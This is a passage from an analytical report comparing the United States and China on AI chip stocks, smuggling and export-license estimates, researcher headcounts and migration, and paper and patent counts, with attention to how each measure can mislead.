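A chip licensed for export is not necessarily installed in a data center, and the H200 shows why this matters. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the export controls should stay because Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If most of these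 were H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, installing them all would have added more than 40 percent to the compute inside China.

But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

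Nvidia stopped these shipments in November (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), after selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter. Estimates of DeepSeek's fleet imply a price of $20,000 to $32,000 per chip, which would make this 75,000 to 120,000 chips. Chinese policy had also held sales down. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, thinks Beijing refused most H200s to create demand for Chinese chips (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*).

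Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

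### Estimating what nobody reports

Researchers estimate chip smuggling from the cases that come to light, because smugglers don't publish accounts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods and estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method tracks chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven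 in court. Epoch AI reduced the figures to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised them to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, its median estimate was 700,000 chips.

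The medians are close, but this is weak evidence because the ranges are so wide. The diversion estimate depends mainly on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the estimate eightfold.

CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 was about 140,000, fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. The estimates for 2025 differ more, with 480,000 H100-equivalents from Epoch AI and 312,000 from ChinaTalk, largely because Epoch AI assumed that about half the smuggled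 chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

Customs records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Errors in trade statistics could explain part of the gap, and some of these chips may be the ones in the criminal cases.

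### How many chips China can make

Huawei's chips account for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. To estimate output without company figures, analysts work out how many chips the available parts would allow:

chips = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip).

Factories cut a wafer, which is a disc of silicon, into dies, the pieces that do the calculating. Yield is the share of dies that work. It falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread randomly, the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area.

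This helps explain why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is slower than the older 910C. Each 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and many of them reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. For the 950, Huawei relies more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters. If SMIC's wafers had 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26 percent of the large dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the small ones. Since more small dies also fit on a wafer, Huawei would get about 32 chips from each wafer instead of about 11. Each new chip has two-thirds of the old one's speed, but each wafer would provide almost twice as much compute.

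For now, though, memory limits Huawei more than wafers do. Its best chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Only 240,000 of the 2026 chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled Korean memory, and 750,000 will use slower memory that limits how well they run models. The stockpile, which Chinese companies built up before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, will probably run out this year.

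Huawei's 1.5 million chips provide as much compute as about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips match 23 million H100s, so Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips but less than 4 percent as much compute. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's measured by computing speed, or 3 percent measured by memory bandwidth. By then, slow chips would be as large a problem as scarce memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from less than threefold to ninefold.

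These forecasts depend on how fast Chinese memory factories expand, which is hard to know. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

### The two totals

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Google has around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide and about 14 million for the five companies. The American estimate is also imprecise. The range for Google's own chips runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference almost as large as China's entire stock.

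| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers by location, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 75% | 15% |
| AI compute by final destination since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | About 14 million | 1.8–1.9 million |
| The same, including Chinese rentals abroad | About 14 million | About 2.8 million |

The 1.8 million figure is ChinaTalk's count without rented chips, and the 1.9 million figure follows from Epoch AI's estimates of chips smuggled into China and chips from other sources. The two counts share much of their sales data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1,590 quintillion operations a second at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s,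 close to both estimates.

On these figures, the United States had about seven times as much compute as China, and about five times as much as Chinese companies could use. The gap probably grew in 2026. Nvidia's expected output alone would more than double the world's stock, while Huawei's would increase the stock inside China by less than half. In the third quarter, Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, about as much compute as China had in total at the start of the year.

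### Renting, idle chips and software

Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Counting chips by owner still attributes the ones OpenAI uses to the right country, because OpenAI rents from American cloud companies, but it may misattribute the ones ByteDance rents abroad.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese developers rent. Zakaria added up known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, then multiplied by a factor for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is based on what American cloud companies could have left after serving American laboratories, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese companies actually use.

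A developer's distance from its rented chips matters little during training, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center. So the time data takes to travel between China and the data center is not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk did, that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The new American rule could be another, because data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. About a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's total could therefore become unavailable in 2027.

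Some of the chips in China may get little use. The government has encouraged data centers in many places as part of a national plan to move computing to the country's west. In *More Than Meets the AI*, Hanso (2025) counted 633 large data centers in 2023. A thousand chips in each of 50 cities can run models for users, but they can't easily train one large model together, because training requires fast connections between all the chips.

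ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by Nick Corvino, tried to estimate China's stock from the work its chips do. Corvino calculated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips in service are busy about 55 percent of the time, so these uses need about 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 559,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any moment, which implies a stock of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

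This matches Zakaria's total almost exactly, but probably by coincidence. Corvino allowed for idle time twice, once with the 55 percent and again with the 20 percent. Dividing only the chips running at a given moment by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million. The 20 percent is a guess based on conversations with experts, and Corvino's range of 10 to 30 percent gives totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

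Weaker software also limits what Chinese chips can do in practice. Leading AI developers have spent years improving CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and badly documented. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with Huawei's engineers on hand, but had to go back to Nvidia. The gap may be closing, however. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. H100-equivalents don't account for software, so they probably overstate China's compute, though by less than they did in 2025.

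### Electricity

China has enough power to run inefficient chips. Each H100-equivalent at Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts. The world average was around 0.7 kilowatts in January 2026, based on the 15 million H100-equivalents and 10 gigawatts reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At Horinger's rate, all the AI chips in China would need about 4 gigawatts. That is less than 1 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2025, though much of that capacity is solar and wind, which don't run all the time.

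In the United States, power may become the main limit. Pilz and colleagues calculated that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. A commenter in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, if American developers run short of power and China learns to make the most advanced chipmaking machines.

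That would probably take until well after 2030. Even if Chinese memory production grows very quickly, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. By comparison, Nvidia should make nearly 100 million in 2028.

### Comparing investment

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That ratio of 23 to 1 is far larger than the gap in compute, mainly because private investment counts only the money that investors put into AI companies. It leaves out what Microsoft or Alibaba spends on data centers from its own revenue, and that spending pays for most of the chips.

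Data on private investment also miss much of the Chinese state's role. Chinese governments set up guidance funds, which combine public money with money from banks, state-owned companies and private investors, and invest it in favored industries. A database of private deals may leave out the public part or count the whole deal as private. Adding the funds' announced sizes would not solve the problem, because funds often raise less than they announce, and a national fund may invest in local funds, so some money would be counted twice. Some of the money also goes to chip factories and other businesses that the American figure would not count as AI companies.

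Capital spending is a better guide to future compute. The $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 is about 37 times the annual average of Alibaba's three-year plan. But this compares four companies with one, and ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei and the state-owned telephone companies also build data centers. The commenter on Huawei's systems estimated that American companies were investing four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts, and that Huawei's system provided about half as much compute per dollar as American companies could get. Together, these two estimates suggest that the United States was adding compute eight to ten times as fast as China, which is closer to the estimates of the stock.

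Prices are also hard to compare. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much processing speed per dollar as the 950DT, but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company therefore loses less by buying Huawei's chips if it mainly wants to run models than if it wants to train them.

According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

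### Why a large compute gap can mean a short lag

A country with a fifth or a seventh of its rival's compute might seem unlikely to stay within months of it. But in a field that grows this fast, even a large gap in compute corresponds to a short time. If the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, and the effective compute in the best training runs grows by a factor of g each year, then

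lag in years = ln k / ln g.

Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. At that rate, a sevenfold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of about nine months, and a fivefold gap to about eight. These estimates are a little longer than most of the measured lags, but they don't account for distillation and published American research, which let Chinese developers skip some of the work.

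The formula also implies that the same compute gap would mean a longer lag if progress slowed. If training runs stopped growing and only methods improved, a sevenfold gap would equal a lag of about 21 months. A shortage of power in the United States could therefore make its existing lead in chips last longer, as long as China didn't use the pause to catch up.

National totals also give little indication of how much compute the best developers use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that these developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as all of China. About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving its roughly one billion users and the rest to research and training. A Chinese developer with far fewer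 customers can devote a larger share of its chips to research, and when it publishes a model's weights, other companies supply much of the compute to run the model.

China's chip shortage is more serious for training than its total stock suggests. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training. A million H20s can handle many user queries, but they are a poor substitute when a company wants to train a much larger model or test many ideas at once.

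## Counting AI researchers by education, origin and workplace

Training AI models takes skilled people as well as chips, so analysts also count AI researchers. China does much better on this measure than on compute. By 2025, more authors at the world's leading AI conference worked in China than in the United States. But the result depends on which researchers analysts count and whether they group them by where they studied or where they work.

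### How a talent count works

An analyst first chooses a population, such as researchers with papers at a conference, people named on a model's technical report or members of a job site. The analyst then finds out where each person earned an undergraduate degree, did graduate study and works now.

Suppose a woman takes her first degree in Beijing, earns a doctorate in California and then joins a company in Shenzhen. Analysts who count researchers by origin would assign her to China, because they usually treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin. Those who count by graduate training would assign her to the United States. Those who count by workplace would assign her to the United States if she published her paper as a doctoral student, but to China if she published it after moving to Shenzhen.

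Which researchers are counted matters just as much. Tsinghua University's 2022 list of 2,000 top AI researchers put 57 percent of them in the United States and 12 percent in China, according to Caixin's *China Has Only a Fraction of the U.S.’ Top AI Research Talent* (2023). Among authors at that year's leading conference, the shares were 42 and 28 percent. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that when the data firm Digital Science counted everyone active in AI research, China had more people than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The American advantage therefore seems to be largest among the most eminent researchers. Lists of eminent researchers probably also favor older people, and 47 percent of China's AI researchers are still students, compared with about 30 percent in the West.

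### MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker

The best-known count comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It sampled researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) calls them roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers, because the conference accepted 21.6 percent of submitted papers in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022. The label is loose, since an acceptance rate describes papers rather than people, and many good researchers never submit to the conference. MacroPolo also reported on a more selective tier, the top 2 percent.

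For the 2025 conference, The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Some of the figures below for earlier years come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
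| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from there | 37% | 58% | 68% |
| First degree in China, among those working in the United States | 27% | 38% | 35% |

China was already ahead by origin in 2019, when 20 percent of authors had an American first degree. That share had fallen to 12 percent by 2025. China overtook the United States by workplace only after 2022. The share of authors with a Chinese first degree has risen by three points since then, so most of China's recent gain in workplace share came from more graduates staying in the country.

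The American share can fall without researchers leaving. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025. If the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, the number working in the United States would have roughly doubled, while the number working in China would have grown about twelvefold. Even the number of Chinese-educated authors at American institutions would have more than doubled.

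China's five-point lead in 2025 is also less certain than a sample of 4,000 people would normally make it, because co-authors often work in the same country. The margin of error on the lead would be about seven points if co-authors always worked in the same country, and less than three if their locations were unrelated. The change since 2019 is far too large to be due to chance.

The United States was still well ahead in the top 2 percent in 2022. For the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers produced about 9 percent of the work in the top tier but about a quarter of the work in the broader upper tier. That study drew its sample using Chinese surnames and had a margin of error of 7.8 points. Surnames are a poor guide to origin, since someone named Li may come from Singapore or the United States. The country of a researcher's first degree is a better guide,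 but by that measure a student who moved from Shanghai to Michigan at 18 is still American.

### Who stays and who returns

To find out whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States, Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. CSET's earlier *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* found that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years. Because Sheehan and Zhuang traced only 100 people, the margin of error on their 87 percent runs from about 79 to 92 percent, which includes CSET's rate.

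A retention rate counts every departure equally. The ten who left for China were only 10 percent of the group, but they included Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company that came closest to the American frontier in 2026. Another of the ten also founded a startup, two became leaders at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

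The Economist found a larger change among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad. The share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. This does not contradict the 87 percent figure, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already settled in the United States by 2019, while The Economist's 2025 sample includes recent graduates and people who studied in other countries.

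The 28 percent may also be too high, because researchers who stay in America often join companies that publish little. Suppose 100 Chinese researchers earn American doctorates, and 20 go home and keep publishing. If half of the other 80 join companies where they stop publishing, a conference sample can include only 60 of the 100, and the return rate will look like 33 percent instead of 20.

Returnees told The Economist that jobs, interesting work and family had outweighed America's stronger research environment. China's Qiming Plan offers some of them salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. American institutions have also turned people away. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China.

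### DeepSeek's authors

Another way to choose which researchers to count is to start from a successful model. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a database of publications. Of the 201 whose affiliations they found, 111 (55 percent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one, 31 of them for just a year. By June 2026, the list had grown to 356 researchers and seven papers. The Hoover Institution (2026) put the share with careers only in China at 53.5 percent and found that 70.3 percent of those who had moved between countries had ended up in China.

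Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers and then fails to keep them. A list of DeepSeek's authors can't show this, because everyone on it worked for a Chinese company and those who stayed in America to work for Google or OpenAI are missing. A study of OpenAI's authors would make American retention look nearly perfect. Sheehan and Zhuang measure retention better because they chose their 100 people before knowing where those people would go.

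The affiliation data also contain strange entries. Zegart and Johnston list authors with past or present ties to Pfizer, to a cancer center in Texas, and to ORCID, an organization that issues ID numbers to distinguish researchers with the same name. Fifteen authors are listed as holding American positions in 2025, including one at Boston Children's Hospital, although they had recently written papers for a company in Hangzhou. Some may have changed jobs, but OpenAlex has probably merged different people with the same name. This happens easily with Chinese names, because many different ones are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

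The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China, but Zegart and Johnston link one of them, Dejian Yang, to a British branch of the drug-research company Pharmaron and a university in Sydney. Others may have made short visits abroad, which would give them a foreign affiliation in the database but no degree.

Treating researchers who share a name as one person mostly adds foreign ties that the person never had, so the true share of DeepSeek authors with careers only in China is probably higher than 55 percent. This strengthens Zegart and Johnston's other conclusion, that China can train people who build near-frontier models without having studied or worked abroad.

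Author lists also include people who aren't researchers. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 30 labeled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, but those contributors included designers and marketing staff, so the share among researchers alone could be quite different.

### The fall in migration to the United States

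Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* charts the net flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States, which is arrivals minus departures. But it describes the decline as a fall in the number moving there, by 89 percent since 2017 and by 80 percent in the last year alone. News coverage, including Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026), repeated these figures.

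A small fall in arrivals can cause a large fall in net flow. If 1,000 people arrive and 900 leave in one year, the net flow is 100. If 920 arrive the next year and 900 leave again, the net flow is 20, so an 8 percent fall in arrivals has reduced net flow by 80 percent.

The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by their research, data repositories and new models. The United States' net gain of AI researchers through migration fell from a peak of about 325 a month in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025, or roughly 312 a year. Zeki counts about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the country, so the gain in 2025 was less than 0.2 percent of the total.

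Zeki's data also leave out China, as Stanford HAI notes in the full report. They are therefore a poor basis for the claim in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) that the United States has the most AI researchers of any country "by far". Digital Science, which includes China in its count, found more AI researchers there than in the United States.

The longer-term risk for the United States is that fewer students will come. Chinese enrollment in American higher education, in all subjects, peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026). Sheehan and Zhuang also see more danger in a decline in new arrivals than in departures. High retention can hide such a decline for years because earlier arrivals are still in the country.

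### China's exit restrictions

Since early 2026, China has required leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission to travel abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary of that report, the requirement is not a complete ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

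Broader rules that took effect on September 15 let China bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the terms were vague and that outsiders would learn how China used them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

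These restrictions will make retention figures harder to interpret. Until now, a rising share of graduates working in China suggested that jobs there had become more attractive, but some of the people who stay may no longer have a choice. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports Bloomberg's view that the policy may also lead researchers with global ambitions to leave early in their careers. China would then keep more of its senior engineers but lose more of its students, and a count of conference authors might not show the loss for several years.

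### What headcounts leave out

NeurIPS papers represent the whole field poorly, and counting them probably favors China. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release their models openly have less reason to keep their methods secret. America's best researchers increasingly work in companies that publish little. Stanford HAI found that industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, even as companies built a growing share of notable models. A professor who leaves Stanford for OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the American count despite still working in the United States.

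Job profiles would capture some of these people, but they cover China poorly. LinkedIn, a common source for such counts, closed its last service for mainland China in 2023. Surveys of employer demand, such as CSET's *China's AI Workforce*, avoid this problem, but they measure the jobs companies want to fill, not the ability of the people they hire.

A headcount also doesn't measure how much compute each researcher has. If each country divided its compute equally among its NeurIPS authors, each author in the United States would have nearly six times as much as each author in China, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's larger number of authors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it can do more research.

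Talent counts are a poor measure of present capability. China had more NeurIPS authors than the United States in 2025, but its best models were still months behind. The counts are more useful for judging future capacity, because a doctoral student who publishes this year may lead a model team in 2030. But how much those future researchers achieve will also depend on chips, employers and how much of the research AI does by then.

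Forecasts of the headcount are also uncertain. The Economist calculated that, if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028. The American share fell by 17 points between 2019 and 2022 and by ten between 2022 and 2025. If it fell by another ten points by 2028, it would be 22 percent, and China would need 44 percent for a two-to-one lead. If half of all authors still have first degrees from China, about 82 percent of those graduates would have to work there, up from 68 percent in 2025. That would be a rise of about 14 points in three years, compared with ten in the previous three.

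## Papers and patents as measures of strength

China publishes more AI papers than any other country and accounts for about three-quarters of the AI patents granted each year. American researchers still contribute to slightly more of the most-cited papers, and later patents cite American patents more often than Chinese ones. National rankings often use paper and patent counts because they are easy to collect, but both are weak evidence of who has the best models. Universities write most AI papers, while companies build nearly all the leading models, and some of those companies publish and patent very little.

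### How analysts identify an AI paper

Databases have no agreed label for AI research, so analysts need a rule for finding it. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, or ASPI (2024), uses search terms to find papers on each technology in Web of Science, a database of journal and conference papers. Stanford HAI uses a program to match titles and abstracts in OpenAlex to a list of 15,000 computer science topics. It found about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, or 41 percent of the computer science publications in the database, so its definition is broad.

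Other analysts count only papers in selected venues. According to *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026), the Nature Index covers 177 journals and one conference, added only in June 2026, across all of science. Such a list excludes weak journals, but it also leaves out many important AI papers, because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

Even a simple count of AI papers depends on the data used. Digital Science found that China published more AI research in 2024 than the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025). In Stanford HAI's data for the same year, China had 17.8 percent of AI papers, slightly less than the 18.3 percent from the United States and Europe combined. But Stanford HAI could not assign 39 percent of papers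 to any country. Among the papers it could assign, China's share was about 29 percent and the American share about 12 percent. The unassigned share jumped in 2024, probably because the database changed, so the three-point fall in the American share that year may not be real.

Stanford HAI counts only English-language papers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University requires at least an English title or abstract, according to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026). Both therefore miss some Chinese work, so China's lead in volume is probably larger than in their data.

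Stricter filters, by contrast, reduce China's lead. The *Technical Appendix* from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, shows that the agency's filters removed about 7 percent of China's science and engineering articles from 2008 to 2023, but only 1.5 percent of American ones. A difference of that size would barely change a Chinese lead of more than two to one.

### How to split credit between countries

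Many AI papers have authors in both countries. Suppose researchers publish ten papers. Four have authors only in China, and four have authors only in the United States. The other two each have four authors in China and one in the United States. The author in the United States is the corresponding author, who is responsible for the paper.

| Counting rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Whole: one credit for every country with an author | 6 | 6 |
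| Fractional: authors share one credit equally | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Corresponding author's country only | 4 | 6 |
| Papers from a single country only | 4 | 4 |

Without the two joint papers, each country would have half the credit under any rule. With them, China's share stays at 50 percent under whole counting, rises to 56 percent under fractional counting and falls to 40 percent if only the corresponding author counts.

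Stanford HAI and CSET use whole counting, which gives every country with an author on a paper full credit for it. ASPI uses fractional counting, which splits the credit among a paper's authors, and it splits an author's share again if the author lists two institutions. The Nature Index publishes both kinds of count. Whole counts add up to more than the number of papers. The ten leading countries and territories together received 155 credits for Stanford HAI's 100 most-cited papers of 2024.

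The rule for assigning papers to countries matters less for trends over time. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) used five such rules, and China's share of work in emerging areas rose under all of them.

### Volume and the most-cited papers

Analysts usually measure a paper's influence by counting its citations in later papers. Older papers have had more time to be cited, so ASPI compares each paper only with others from the same year and counts the most-cited 10 percent. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* gives a figure from the Nature Index for citations of AI papers in top journals.

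| Measure | Source | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | Stanford HAI | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | Stanford HAI | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Citations of AI papers in top journals, 2024 | Yicai Global | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2021 | Stanford HAI | 33 | 64 |
| The same, 2022 | Stanford HAI | 34 | 58 |
| The same, 2023 | Stanford HAI | 34 | 50 |
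| The same, 2024 | Stanford HAI | 41 | 46 |

China's lead is much larger at ASPI's threshold, which counts papers in the top 10 percent. According to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), China published the most such papers in 69 of 74 technologies from 2021 to 2025. These included natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, where the United States narrowly led in the previous edition. In machine learning, China published more than three times as many of these papers as any other country.

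The top tenth of AI papers from 2024 would include about 26,000, while the top 100 are only 0.04 percent of the total. A country with many competent research groups will fill much of the top tenth, but the top 100 depends more on a few exceptional groups. Stanford University and Google each contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* found a similar pattern for "disruptive" papers, which turn later research in a new direction. China had a smaller share of the top 1 percent by this measure than of the top 10 percent.

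The American lead in the top 100 papers of 2024 is also fragile. These papers have had little time to collect citations, so the list may change. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately from China, with 15 papers. If at least six of those had no author in mainland China, China and Hong Kong together were ahead of the United States.

### Companies that keep their methods secret

Universities produced 68 percent of AI papers in 2024 and companies only 11 percent. But of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI identified for 2025, companies alone made 87 and universities alone made one. A count of papers therefore mostly measures the output of organizations that don't build frontier models.

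American companies' growing secrecy distorts the count further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models, while DeepSeek has published its methods in detail. Other researchers can't cite a secret method, so secrecy lowers the American count even when the models keep improving.

This may explain much of the recent American decline in Stanford HAI's top 100. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of company papers on the list fell by 13 and the number of American papers fell by 12. But some of the missing company papers may have been Chinese, and American universities may also have had fewer papers on the list.

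### Applications, grants and patent families

A patent application is a request for protection, and a grant means that a patent office has approved it. A company that wants to protect one invention in three countries has to apply in each. Analysts group these filings into one patent family so that they count the invention only once. They call it an international family if it includes publications in at least two jurisdictions. Filing abroad costs extra, so an international family suggests that the applicant expects the invention to be valuable.

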